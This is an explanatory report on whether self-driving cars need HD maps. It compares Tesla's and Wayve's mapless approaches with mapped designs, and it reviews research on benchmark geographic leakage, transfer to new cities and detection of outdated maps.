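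The model also needs a route. Suppose half the recorded drivers turn left at a fork and half turn right. Without a route, a model that minimises its average squared error will plan a path down the middle and into the barrier between the two roads. So navigation software uses an SD map to give the model a command such as "turn left", or a line marking the route. If the SD map is missing a road closure, the car will drive up to the closure and have to deal with it there.

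A model trained to imitate human drivers sees few examples of how to get back into its lane, because people rarely drift half a metre out of it. One small error can therefore put the car in a situation that the training hardly covered, where further errors are more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a model errs with probability ε at each step under the training conditions, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow with εT² rather than εT. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, the upper limit on expected mistakes rises from 0.1 to 100.

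Reinforcement learning in simulation is one remedy. The model drives on a simulated street where other road users react to it, and its score rises when it makes progress and falls when it collides or leaves the road. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Because the model's errors affect what happens next in the simulation, it gets practice in recovering from them. However, the simulator is also a prepared environment, and a model can learn habits that work only there. Wayve (2026), a British company that develops end-to-end driving, describes its GAIA models as world simulators that generate realistic driving video.

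Some methods use a perfect map during training. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), Dian Chen, Brady Zhou and colleagues first trained a driving model that received the exact layout of the simulated roads and the position of every other road user. They then used that model to teach a second one, which received only camera images. The second model could drive without a map, but its training relied throughout on the first model's access to exact information.

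End-to-end driving and online mapping also overlap. VAD, the model that planned almost as well with its cameras blanked out, is end-to-end but predicts lane lines and road edges as an intermediate step.

### The case for leaving out the HD map

Companies that take this approach mainly argue that they can expand without surveying each city, that their cars have no stored lane lines to go out of date, and that a model trained in many places learns general driving skills.

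Tesla makes the strongest claims about how easily cars without detailed maps can expand to new cities. Elluswamy said that new cities had taken relatively little effort, and he expected the time needed to launch in one to "trend towards zero", until the service covers whole states. He also said that Tesla's record disproved the claim that safe driving needs lidar, radar and HD maps. By July 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car and, by Tesla's account, without a notable incident.

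That record is too short to prove his point. If incidents occur at random, having none in 380,000 miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as about one every 127,000 miles (three divided by the distance). Tesla also decided which incidents counted as notable. The miles were not typical either, because in Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando the service kept to less busy neighbourhoods outside the city centres, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News (2026).

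The argument about outdated maps is stronger. A car with no stored lane lines cannot follow an old one into a new kerb, and the first car to reach a changed street is no worse off than later cars. But road markings can be outdated too. After roadworks, faint old lines often remain next to the new ones, and a camera-based system can follow the wrong set.

Wayve puts more weight on training across many places, and it tests its system around the world on what it calls a Global Road Trip. A model that has trained on thousands of junctions can't do well by memorising a few. Similarly, Elluswamy said the reason for running a few cars in each of several cities, instead of many in one, was to show that the software is general.

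Waymo disagrees. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation.

Chinese carmakers moved away from HD maps at about the same time. Their first city driving features worked only where a detailed map existed, so coverage grew one city at a time. China also allows only licensed companies to survey roads for navigation maps. In April 2023 Huawei, which supplies driving software to several carmakers, announced a version that it said would not rely on HD maps in cities. XPeng and Li Auto made the same change, and by the summer of 2024 both offered such features across much of the country. These were Level 2 features, so they show that a car can assist a driver who is watching the road on streets without an HD map, but not whether it could drive those streets alone.

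### Where Tesla and Wayve stand in late 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance for Tesla owners and is separate from the company's robotaxi service. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report for Tencent. The robotaxi service is far smaller. By the end of September, its cars had driven nearly 3.2 million km without a supervisor on board.

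In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers with no staff in the car. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists the others as Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Some of the cars are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026) describes a stop button that makes the car pull over and connects the passenger to support staff.

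On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that the company did not make clear whether the total includes supervised driving. The difference could be large. In July, according to CTV News, only about 15 per cent of the miles that paying customers had travelled were without a monitor in the car (380,000 of 2.5 million). The size of the fleet is uncertain too. Kothari cites a website that counts more than 1,300 vehicles using crowdsourced and public data, while Xinhua reported 420 registered in Texas in early September.

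Wayve is at an earlier stage with passengers. Its service with Uber began in London on 3 September 2026 and covers the whole city except the airports. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a licensed driver sits at the wheel and that the approval is for up to 15 vehicles in a one-year trial. The wide area fits Wayve's claim that it does not need to prepare each street, but because a person is ready to intervene, the service gives little evidence of how the software would perform alone.

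Wayve also sells its software to carmakers. Mercedes-Benz plans to fit it to its cars within two years, for driver assistance in cities and on motorways. The agreement is Wayve's third for consumer cars in nine months, according to *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026).

### How Tesla prepares its robotaxi areas

Before the Austin launch in June 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere". But Tesla has opened its service one city at a time, within boundaries, which has led some people to suspect that it maps those areas after all.

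Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026) reports that Tesla's overall service area in Austin grew from about 20 square miles to roughly 245 in nine months. Teslarati wrote before the launch that Tesla would begin in the safest parts of the city, and choosing easy streets is a kind of preparation even if nobody maps them.

Tesla also tests its software before it starts service in a city. On its first-quarter call, Tesla (2026) named "rigorous validation" as the factor that limited expansion. On the July call, its executives gave other reasons, including local regulations and operational problems that they wanted to solve with a small fleet. All of these reasons may be true, but outsiders cannot tell from the boundary of a service area whether it is due to regulation, a shortage of depots or a weakness in the software.

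There is also some evidence of local tuning. Hawkins reports in *Elon Musk’s robotaxi fantasy is starting to unravel* that Musk said in April 2025 there was "some value to having a localized set of parameters for different regions". Hawkins takes this to mean operating limits, such as no service during a blizzard in Manhattan, but it could also mean settings for local traffic rules or model weights trained separately for each region. Separately trained weights would make the car much more dependent on its launch city.

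The claim that Tesla secretly uses HD maps is still a rumour. In *Tesla is mapping Austin, Texas for Robotaxi service and Cybertruck FSD*, the fan site Tesla Oracle describes company cars in Austin with equipment on their roofs and guesses that one device was a lidar or mapping unit. Even if it was a lidar, Tesla could have used the readings to build a stored map, to train a model, or to check the distances estimated from the cameras. Only the first use would mean that the cars drive with an HD map. According to Teslarati, the City of Austin's list of operators put Tesla in the "testing" phase and the robotaxi company Motional in the "mapping" phase. This is mild evidence against a mapping programme, but it depends on what the city knew and how it chose its labels.

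The speed of Tesla's expansion doesn't show whether it surveyed the area first, either. The area covers 245 square miles, or about 635 square kilometres. If each square kilometre has 10 km of streets, surveying them in both directions at 30 km/h would take about 420 hours of driving. Ten cars could do that in little more than a week, though turning the recordings into a map would take much longer. Tesla could have surveyed the whole area in the time it had, but no public evidence shows that it did, and the company says it doesn't need to.

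### What a mapless car still depends on

A car without such a map often depends most on a person at the wheel, as with Tesla's FSD customers and Wayve's London drivers. Besides the driver, the cars themselves can differ, so Tesla can't simply apply its experience with customers' cars to its robotaxis. Elluswamy said in 2025 that the Austin robotaxis would have microphones, which the customer version lacked, to detect emergency vehicles.

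When nobody is on board, people may still help from a distance. Electrek reported in March 2026 that Tesla was remotely supervising even the cars with no human monitor inside. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes answers from seven US companies, including Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven use remote helpers, and none would disclose how often the helpers intervene.

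Tesla's helpers are unusual in that they can drive the car themselves. TechSpot reports that Tesla described this as a last resort, and that a helper can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo (2026) and Zoox replied to the senator that their helpers only give advice, which the car can reject. Expanding Zoox's service area also requires preparing people, because the company gives its helpers extra training when the area grows.

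Cars that use detailed maps also get remote help. Waymo has about 70 helpers on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If mapless cars needed help much more often, that would suggest people were filling in for the missing map, but the companies keep secret the figures that could show this.

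Remote help needs a data connection. Musk said in July that robotaxis must have coverage everywhere, and that Tesla was adding Starlink satellite links to the Cybercab because mobile coverage has gaps, even in Silicon Valley. A car that loses its connection should be able to stop safely by itself. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. There may be no such place nearby in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge.

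The model also depends on training data about both the streets and the car it drives. Musk said Tesla could not put many Cybercabs on the road until it had gathered driving data specific to that vehicle, using versions with steering wheels and pedals. Millions of miles of data from the Model Y were evidently not enough for a car with a different chassis.

If a company concentrates its training in the launch city, the model can store part of that city in its weights. It may learn that the left lane at a certain junction always ends, and move over before the cameras can detect the merge. This stored knowledge works as a map and can go out of date like one, but engineers can't check it for an old lane line or correct a single junction. Tesla has not published how much of its training data comes from Austin, so outsiders can't tell how far this applies to its robotaxis.

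### Is any automated driving truly mapless?

TomTom, which sells maps to carmakers, disputes that automated cars can drive without a map. In *There's no such thing as mapless automated driving*, an article on the company's site, Bansal (2026) argues that sensors show only what is in range, that trained models can predict things that aren't there, and that a map keeps those predictions consistent with the real world. The article also promotes TomTom's product for automated driving, which Volkswagen's software company has chosen, and it reports no test comparing a car's driving with and without a map.

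The claim is partly true. Any car that takes a passenger to an address needs a road network to plan the route, so in that sense no robotaxi is mapless. But this doesn't prove much, because Tesla and Wayve reject only HD maps and don't deny that a car needs a road network. Bansal also quotes a TomTom executive who says that a car needs a map to show its driver what it intends to do. But software can draw that display from the model's own output, and the display doesn't help steer the car.

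The key claim is that safe driving needs stored, lane-level detail. The argument about range is sound, since no camera can detect a bend behind a hill. But a car can slow down when it can't see far enough, as a careful driver does on an unfamiliar road. The map may therefore improve speed and comfort more than safety, at least where slowing down is itself safe. The argument about reality is weaker, because a map records the road as it was when surveyed, and if the road has since changed, the sensors are the better guide.

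If Tesla's account of its cars is accurate, they already carry passengers without stored lane-level detail, which counts against the strongest form of TomTom's claim. But they might still be safer with a good map. To test this, someone would have to run the same software on the same streets, first with the route alone and then with lane-level detail added.

### Designs in between

Most designs store something about the road in advance. They differ in how much, and in what can go wrong when a street changes.

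| Design | Stored before the trip | What a change in the street can make wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed HD map (Waymo, Zoox) | Lanes, edges, signals and rules to within centimetres | Any of these, until the company updates the map |
| Crowdsourced map (Mobileye) | Lanes and landmarks from customers' cars | Any of these, until enough cars have passed |
| Online mapping with a memory | Maps that cars drew on earlier visits | Lines from the last visit |
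| Online mapping with light priors (Yin and colleagues) | Road network and satellite image | Missing junctions, old paint in the image |
| End-to-end driving with a route (Tesla, Wayve) | Road network, and whatever the weights retain of training streets | The route, and any memorised layout |

Less stored detail does not always mean less dependence. A model with only a satellite image could follow the image too closely, while a car with a full HD map could check every line against its sensors.

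A mapless system with a memory can turn into a mapped one. HRMapNet, for example, saves the maps it draws while driving and uses them as a prior the next time a car comes by. This helps when a bus hides the kerb on the second visit. But if the first car drew the kerb in the wrong place, the next one starts with that error, and no surveyor has checked the map.

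## Do systems that read the road from sensors work in places they have not seen?

Systems that read the road from sensors do work in places they have not seen, but less well than in familiar places. The usual tests make the difference hard to see because most test scenes lie on or near streets where the models trained, so a model can get part of its score by remembering the street. Shon and colleagues avoided this problem, called geographic leakage, by testing on streets separate from those used in training.

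### Test streets that the models already know

Researchers mostly test online mapping on two sets of recorded drives, nuScenes (from Boston and Singapore) and Argoverse 2 (from six US cities). The datasets cover only about 5 and 17 square kilometres respectively, and the recording cars returned to the same streets many times. The makers of both datasets separated training drives from test drives by time, not by place. This suited the datasets' main purpose, detecting vehicles and pedestrians and predicting their movements, because the traffic on a street changes from one drive to the next. It suits mapping less well, because kerbs and lane lines mostly stay where they are.

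Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that 85.5 per cent of test scenes in nuScenes were within 5 metres of a training scene, as were 41.9 per cent in Argoverse 2. They then re-split both datasets so that training and test scenes came from different streets in the same cities, and retrained several models. The mean average precision of MapTRv2, the later version of MapTR, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. A version of MapTRv2 that used lidar as well as cameras also fell, from 65.8 to 20.1 on nuScenes. When the test scenes came from cities that were not in the training data, MapTRv2's average fell further, to 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

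Lilja and colleagues also found more direct signs that models had memorised streets, which lower scores alone don't prove. MapTR uses images from a single moment, yet it drew a branch to a parallel road that no camera could see and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. It drew neither when it was trained on different streets from those used for testing. In another test, they trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original division of the data, but by at most 0.7 on the new one, which suggests that the extra frames helped it map those particular streets and made almost no difference elsewhere.

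### Separating memory of a place from familiar road shapes

MapTRv2 could have lost nearly two-thirds of its nuScenes score on new streets because it had memorized the streets it trained on, because the new roads had shapes that were rare in its training data, or both. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) presents a way to separate these two causes.

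For every validation scene they recorded the distance to the nearest training scene, and also how much the road's shape differed from the most similar training scene anywhere. To compare two scenes, they paired up the lane dividers, road edges and crossings in one with those in the other and measured the Fréchet distance between each pair. Imagine a person walking along one line and a dog along the other, with neither allowed to turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. The difference between the scenes is then

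- difference = (sum of distances for paired lines + δ × number of unpaired lines) / (number of pairs + number of unpaired lines)

where δ is a fixed penalty. With invented figures, two pairs of lines that are 1 and 3 metres apart and one unpaired line with a penalty of 10 metres give a difference of 14 / 3, or about 4.7 metres.

In the original nuScenes data, scenes far from any training scene also tend to have less familiar shapes (the correlation is 0.72). A plain comparison of near and far scenes would therefore mix the two effects. So Hubbertz and colleagues split the scenes at 5 metres and selected a near group and a far group with almost the same spread of shape differences. They then compared the median shape error, M, which is the typical Fréchet distance between a true line and the line that the model drew for it:

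- localisation overfitting score = (M_far − M_close) / M_close

Overfitting means learning the training examples so closely that performance suffers on anything else. The score here is how much a model's median error rises, in per cent, from roads near its training streets to similarly shaped roads farther away. On nuScenes it was 24.73 per cent for MapTRv2, much the same for the original MapTR, 33.19 per cent for a model called MGMap and 57.07 per cent for another called MapQR. If a model's median error is 2 metres near its training streets, it would be about 2.5 metres farther away with a score of 24.73 per cent, and about 3.1 metres with a score of 57.07 per cent. On Argoverse 2 the scores were lower, from 7.29 per cent for MapTRv2 to 22.06 per cent for MapTR and MGMap.

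Hubbertz and colleagues also trained and tested MapTRv2 on several divisions of each dataset. Two of these divisions were geographically separate, one made by Lilja and colleagues and the other by Tianyuan Yuan and colleagues. Hubbertz's team added a division that makes the training and validation roads as different in shape as possible.

| Division of the data | Validation scenes within 5 m of a training scene | Average difference in road shape | Mean average precision | Median shape error |
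|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, original | 79.47% | 8.32 m | 60.95 | 1.94 m |
| nuScenes, separate places (Lilja) | 0.95% | 14.66 m | 24.96 | 4.07 m |
| nuScenes, separate places (Yuan) | 0% | 13.85 m | 28.53 | 3.24 m |
| nuScenes, separate shapes | 8.53% | 21.08 m | 28.37 | 4.17 m |
| Argoverse 2, original | 44.89% | 8.98 m | 63.97 | 1.77 m |
| Argoverse 2, separate places (Lilja) | 0% | 11.37 m | 49.53 | 2.40 m |
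| Argoverse 2, separate places (Yuan) | 0% | 10.47 m | 57.61 | 2.13 m |
| Argoverse 2, separate shapes | 4.73% | 26.51 m | 34.13 | 2.59 m |

(MapTRv2's 60.95 is lower than the 72.7 that Lilja and colleagues reported because it comes from the validation scenes and theirs from the test scenes.)

The raw drop in performance overstates how much the systems rely on memorised places. Median error is 110 or 67 per cent higher on the two geographic divisions of nuScenes than on the original division, but only about 25 per cent higher when road shape is held equal. As the table shows, the roads in the geographic divisions are also less familiar in shape, and each division has its own training and test data. On Argoverse 2, neither geographic division has any overlap between training and test locations within 5 metres, yet MapTRv2 scores eight points higher on one than on the other. Memory of places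 can't explain that difference, which Hubbertz and colleagues attribute to more varied road shapes in the training set. Separating the Argoverse 2 data by road shape lowered the score much more than separating it by place.

The 25 per cent figure is probably too low, though. The far group starts just beyond 5 metres from a training scene, and such models typically draw a map of about 60 by 30 metres. A scene 6 metres from a training scene therefore shows mostly the same road, and a model could still benefit from having memorised it. For MapTRv2 on nuScenes, the true effect of not having memorised a place is likely between 25 per cent and the raw rise.

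Road shape does not explain everything else either. Across scenes in the original nuScenes data, MapTRv2's error correlated more strongly with shape (0.568) than with distance (0.379), but shape still accounts for only about a third of the variation. On the two geographic divisions of nuScenes, the correlation with shape fell to 0.226 and 0.275, so shape leaves most of the variation between new streets unexplained.

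Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, show that unfamiliar road shapes can mislead these systems. They took 100 nuScenes scenes in which one side of the road diverges from the other, as at a fork or a merge. From ordinary camera images, MapTR drew 31 as symmetrical roads, and an older model, VectorMapNet, drew 60. At a fork, a model making this mistake can draw a straight kerb across the turning. The scenes came from the validation set, so most were probably near training streets, and training nearby did not prevent the mistake. Lou and colleagues blame the design of the models and a shortage of such roads in the training data.

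More varied training data might therefore help more than a larger amount of data. Hubbertz and colleagues removed near-duplicate road shapes from the original nuScenes training set, and MapTRv2 scored 61.48 when trained on the remaining 76 per cent of scenes, slightly better than when trained on all of them. Removing the same number at random lowered the score to 59.36. Pruning can't add kinds of road that are missing from the data, and its results were mixed when the training and test streets were separate. The best pruned set gained 1.5 points on Lilja's division, but no pruned set beat the full one on Yuan's.

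### Models that plan a path directly

End-to-end models could escape this problem, because a benchmark scores the path they plan and not the map they draw. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) checked this on NAVSIMv1, a widely used benchmark made from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A model receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the car's path for the next four seconds. The other road users then move as they did in the recording, whatever the car does. A plan that leaves the road or causes a collision normally scores zero. Other plans score up to 100 for progress, comfort and keeping clear of imminent collisions.

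In the standard NAVSIMv1 split, 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues made a new split in which the training and test scenes come from separate areas of the same four cities. They trained each model once on the standard training set and once on the new one, then tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the standard training set could include other drives along the same streets as the test scenes.

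| Model | Score, standard training | Score, separate areas | Points lost where a standard training drive had passed | Points lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (the car's own motion only) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The models with sensors lost points almost entirely at places where a standard training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. Elsewhere, the standard versions drove no better than the new ones, and LTF's new version did better than its standard one, which the researchers trace to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. Ego-MLP has no sensors and can't recognise a place, and its losses in the two groups of places were too close to tell apart.

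Scores fell by 3.4 to 6.1 points, but the share of plans that failed completely, scoring zero, about doubled. It rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7 to 5.5 per cent for DrivoR.

The usual comparison, which tests each version on its own test set, would have missed most of this effect. When Poh and colleagues made that comparison, DiffusionDrive lost only 2.1 points and LTF 0.3, while Ego-MLP gained 2.3. The new test set was evidently easier in some respects. Because the test scenes changed along with the training, the raw comparison concealed the effect of memory here, just as it had exaggerated it with MapTRv2.

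DiffusionDrive also draws a map as a side task, and about 65 per cent of the mapped area is hidden from the car's sensors. With standard training, its map of the road surface was about as accurate in the hidden area as in the visible one (an overlap with the true road of 0.65 against 0.66, where 1 is perfect). When it was trained and tested in separate areas, the overlap fell to 0.48 in the hidden area and 0.54 in the visible one. Leaving the map task out of the training kept the gap between the standard and separate-area versions at about 5.5 points, so DiffusionDrive had learned the places even without training in drawing maps.

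Poh and colleagues used the nuScenes dataset to compare two versions of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that also draws a map. The version trained and tested on separate streets planned paths that were on average 0.76 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.61 metres for the other version. It also planned more paths that hit something, 0.79 per cent compared with 0.08 per cent. The two versions had different test sets and the figures are not adjusted for this, so memory of the training streets may not account for all of the difference.

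### A result that points the other way

Three months earlier, *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) had concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's high scores. The researchers retrained DrivoR without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it there on NAVSIMv2. This version of the benchmark adds a second round of computer-rendered scenes that start from positions near the recorded path, and the surrounding traffic can react to the car. DrivoR's score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They did the same with two of the simulated towns in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions determine what it meets next. The driving score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2.

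Poh and colleagues then repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv1. Both models lost nearly 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so perhaps a third of the other two models' loss there did not come from failing to recognise streets.

Both results may be right, since they come from different models and different tests. In a recorded scene the car starts exactly where a human driver once was, so a memorized path fits well, but it may fit much less well from a rendered position off to one side. In Bench2Drive, DrivoR completed only 24 per cent of the routes even with full training, so its score had little room to fall. DrivoR seems to have memorized places to some extent, because it lost 3.4 points in Poh's main comparison. But neither team reports the most direct check,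 which would be DrivoR's performance on recorded Pittsburgh scenes after training without Pittsburgh data.

In their main experiment, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot, so the model could not detect any of the traffic around it. On NAVSIMv1 it scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features. On Bench2Drive it scored 34.7, compared with 61.0 with cameras. A high score on NAVSIMv1 is therefore weak evidence that a model responds to traffic, whether or not it has stored features of the street.

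### Other cities and other countries

Road layouts, markings and the side of the road people drive on can all differ in a new country. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) includes a test of SparseDrive trained only on data from Boston. Its planned paths differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent in Boston to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent in the Singapore districts. The test again used recorded drives, so the planned paths did not affect what happened next.

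Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested the same move in closed loop. They trained a planner to imitate drivers in Boston and let it control every moving vehicle in nine-second simulated scenes from Singapore. It reached its goal in 42 per cent of them. It left the road in 36 per cent and collided in about 4 per cent, and in most of the other failures it ran out of time.

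However, much of that failure was not caused by the change of city. A planner trained in the same way on 3,200 scenes from Singapore reached its goal there in only 55 per cent of cases. Training in Boston instead therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points, and the remaining failures occurred because this kind of planner was weak even in the city where it was trained. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell how much of a poor result in a new place is due to the place. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) sets a baseline for one of its tests of driving models that combine images and language. The models train only on data from countries where traffic keeps right and are then tested on data from countries where it keeps left, and researchers measure how far they fall below a score from familiar conditions. A separate test uses models trained only on data from China and measures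 how they perform in Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea, and elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues improved the planner's results in Singapore without anyone having to drive there. They built a simulation from the city's lane-level map, speed limits and rough traffic densities, and let copies of the planner practise in it together. The success rate rose to between 87 and 94 per cent. Practising in a simulated Boston helped much less. The planner received the positions of lanes, road edges and nearby vehicles as data rather than camera images, so the test can't show whether a camera-based system would work on Singapore's streets.

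A company could adapt its cars to a new city by training them on an HD map of it, then send them out without the map on board. *CityGen* (2026) also uses HD maps, to generate training images in the style of a new city. A car trained in these ways would have no stored lane lines to follow, but preparing it for each city would still require a map.

*TerraZero* (2026) offers some evidence that local preparation isn't always needed. Its driving policy learned in simulation from rewards, without human examples. A version trained only on US maps, where traffic keeps right, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. A version whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. Wang and colleagues show that a planner that had learned from Singapore's drivers kept left in Boston and hit another car head-on. Imitation seems to have taught that planner to keep left, whereas the *TerraZero*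 policy learned to follow whatever lanes it was placed in. The *TerraZero* policy also trained on several US cities and with varied vehicle physics, which may be why it transferred better to new places than Wang's planner did after practice in Boston alone.

The number of places a system is trained in probably matters a good deal. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three methods trained in one town of the CARLA driving simulator. In four unseen towns, again in closed loop, the methods completed between 5.8 and 14.3 per cent of their tasks on average. DrivoR's training data for Bench2Drive came from 12 towns, and removing two of them did not hurt its performance. The models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits Hubbertz and colleagues' finding that varied training roads help.

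### Different cars and cameras

A model can also fail in a new vehicle, because it has learned how the road looks from one set of cameras. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* describes an attempt to run a mapping model on a golf cart at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers chose a model designed to work with different sensors. It first labels the ground as road, marking or crossing and then draws lines from those labels, so the line-drawing stage does not use raw images. After training on the nuScenes dataset, the model scored 48.8 on nuScenes, 14.8 on the Argoverse 2 dataset and 13.0 on the campus.

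These drops can't be attributed to the sensors alone. The cart had two forward-facing cameras instead of the six on a nuScenes car, but the campus roads were also different, and people had labelled them to different standards. To isolate the effect of the sensors, someone would have to drive two camera layouts along the same streets.

Adding campus data to the training raised the campus score to 56.9, higher than the model's score on nuScenes. But the team had split its scenes at random into training and test sets, and all of them came from about 3.3 km of road. Almost every test scene must have been close to a training scene, so the score shows that the model could learn those roads, but not how well it would do on another campus. The researchers also ran the adapted model on a campus area outside both sets, but they give no score for it. The model captured the lane dividers and crossings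 there well, but struggled where traffic delineators at a construction site blocked the view.

A simulator lets researchers change only the cameras. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) describes a study of this kind by Stelzer and colleagues, run in the CARLA simulator. The models drove worse when tested with a different sensor layout from the one they were trained on, and training on several layouts made them more robust. This fits Musk's remark about needing driving data from the Cybercab itself.

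### What company claims of driving in new cities show

Companies that drive without HD maps often point to the number of cities where their cars have driven. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Wayve on driving in 500 cities. They accept that large models can manage a new city that resembles their training data, but say that cities with distinctly different traffic still require local driving data. The number of cities is a useful measure of variety, but to judge the driving, an outsider also needs to know the miles driven in each city, how often a person intervened, who was supervising, and what local data the model had trained on.

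The distance driven matters because a short drive without interventions proves very little. Suppose a car needs one intervention per 1,000 miles at home and five times as many in a new city. On a 20-mile visit, it would still have a 90 per cent chance of needing none, compared with 98 per cent if it drove as well as it does at home. Fifty such visits to different cities would be more informative, since the expected number of interventions would be five instead of one. But the total would only describe the average city, and one very difficult city could easily go unnoticed.

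Outsiders mostly lack figures on how often people intervene. The companies that answered Senator Markey kept the figures for their remote helpers secret, although these helpers are the people most likely to deal with a robotaxi's trouble on an unfamiliar street. Where a driver sits at the wheel, as in Wayve's London service, a company could publish how often the driver took over, preferably with the reasons, because the count also depends on how cautious the driver is.

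Local data is the hardest part to judge from outside, and for Tesla it may matter most. Elluswamy's remark that new cities take little effort is hard to assess because Tesla's customers drive all over the United States. The company could have trained its model on recordings from Dallas or Miami long before a robotaxi carried a passenger there. This would be a real and legitimate advantage, but a smooth launch in Dallas would then be weak evidence of how the same car would do in a country where Tesla has few customers.

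The Chinese driver-assistance systems raise the same problem, because customers' cars could record streets everywhere they went. A fair test of any of these companies' systems would compare intervention rates on streets in the training data with rates on similarly difficult streets left out of it. Only the company can sort streets into these two groups, because only it knows where its training data came from.

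## What do experiments show when the map is wrong or missing?

A badly wrong map did more harm than no map in the few experiments that tested both. How much this matters on the road depends on how often maps are wrong and how reliably a car can detect the errors.

### How often roads change and how well software detects it

In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) made the first public dataset of real map changes. They searched thousands of hours of driving by a self-driving fleet and collected over 200 drives in which lane lines or crossings no longer matched the car's HD map. They also divided six US cities into 30-metre squares and estimated how many would change in five months. The estimates were 6.8 per thousand squares in Pittsburgh, 5.6 in Detroit and 0.7 in Palo Alto. A 3 km trip crosses about 100 squares, so a car with a five-month-old map would cross an average of about 0.7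 changed squares per trip in Pittsburgh and 0.07 in Palo Alto. These figures leave out roadworks and other temporary changes, which are far more common in cities.

Lambert and Hays then trained networks to compare the map with the sensor data and decide whether the two agreed. Real changes were too rare to train on, so they edited correct maps, for example by deleting a crossing or changing the colour of a lane line. Their best model was right 83.8 per cent of the time on edited maps but 73.4 per cent on real changes, where guessing would give 50. (Both figures average the accuracy on changed and unchanged scenes.)

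One of their controls shows how misleading the edited maps could be. A model that received only the map, with no view of the street, scored 84.4 per cent on edited maps but 54.3 per cent on real changes. It had nothing to compare the map with, so it must have learned to recognise signs of editing, such as a lopsided crossing.

Even 73.4 per cent is too low for a car to act on. The best model detected 72 per cent of real changes and raised a false alarm on 26 per cent of unchanged scenes. If it classified each of 1,000 Pittsburgh squares once, it would detect five of the seven that had changed and raise about 258 false alarms, so only one alarm in 50 would be correct. A mapping team could combine results from many cars, but a single car has only its own results.

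Newer methods still detect map changes poorly. In *RTMap*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their system on real crossings that had appeared or disappeared. It caught 48.9 per cent of the changes, compared with 40.0 per cent for Lambert and Hays's method on the same task, and its average accuracy was 57.4 per cent against 54.1. The system missed about half of the changes and raised an alarm at a third of unchanged scenes, which is not far from guessing, though Du and colleagues call this performance robust. Leaving out the map elements it judged outdated still reduced its average sideways error in locating the car from 16.3 to 12.5 cm.

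After detecting a change, the car also needs the new layout. In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) gave a model camera images and an old map and had it produce a current one. The model scored 78.8 out of 100 overall, with 78.5 on elements that had not changed and 14.0 on elements that had. To score on a changed element, it had to both draw the element correctly and label it as changed. A model can do very well overall by copying the old map, because most of any old map is still right.

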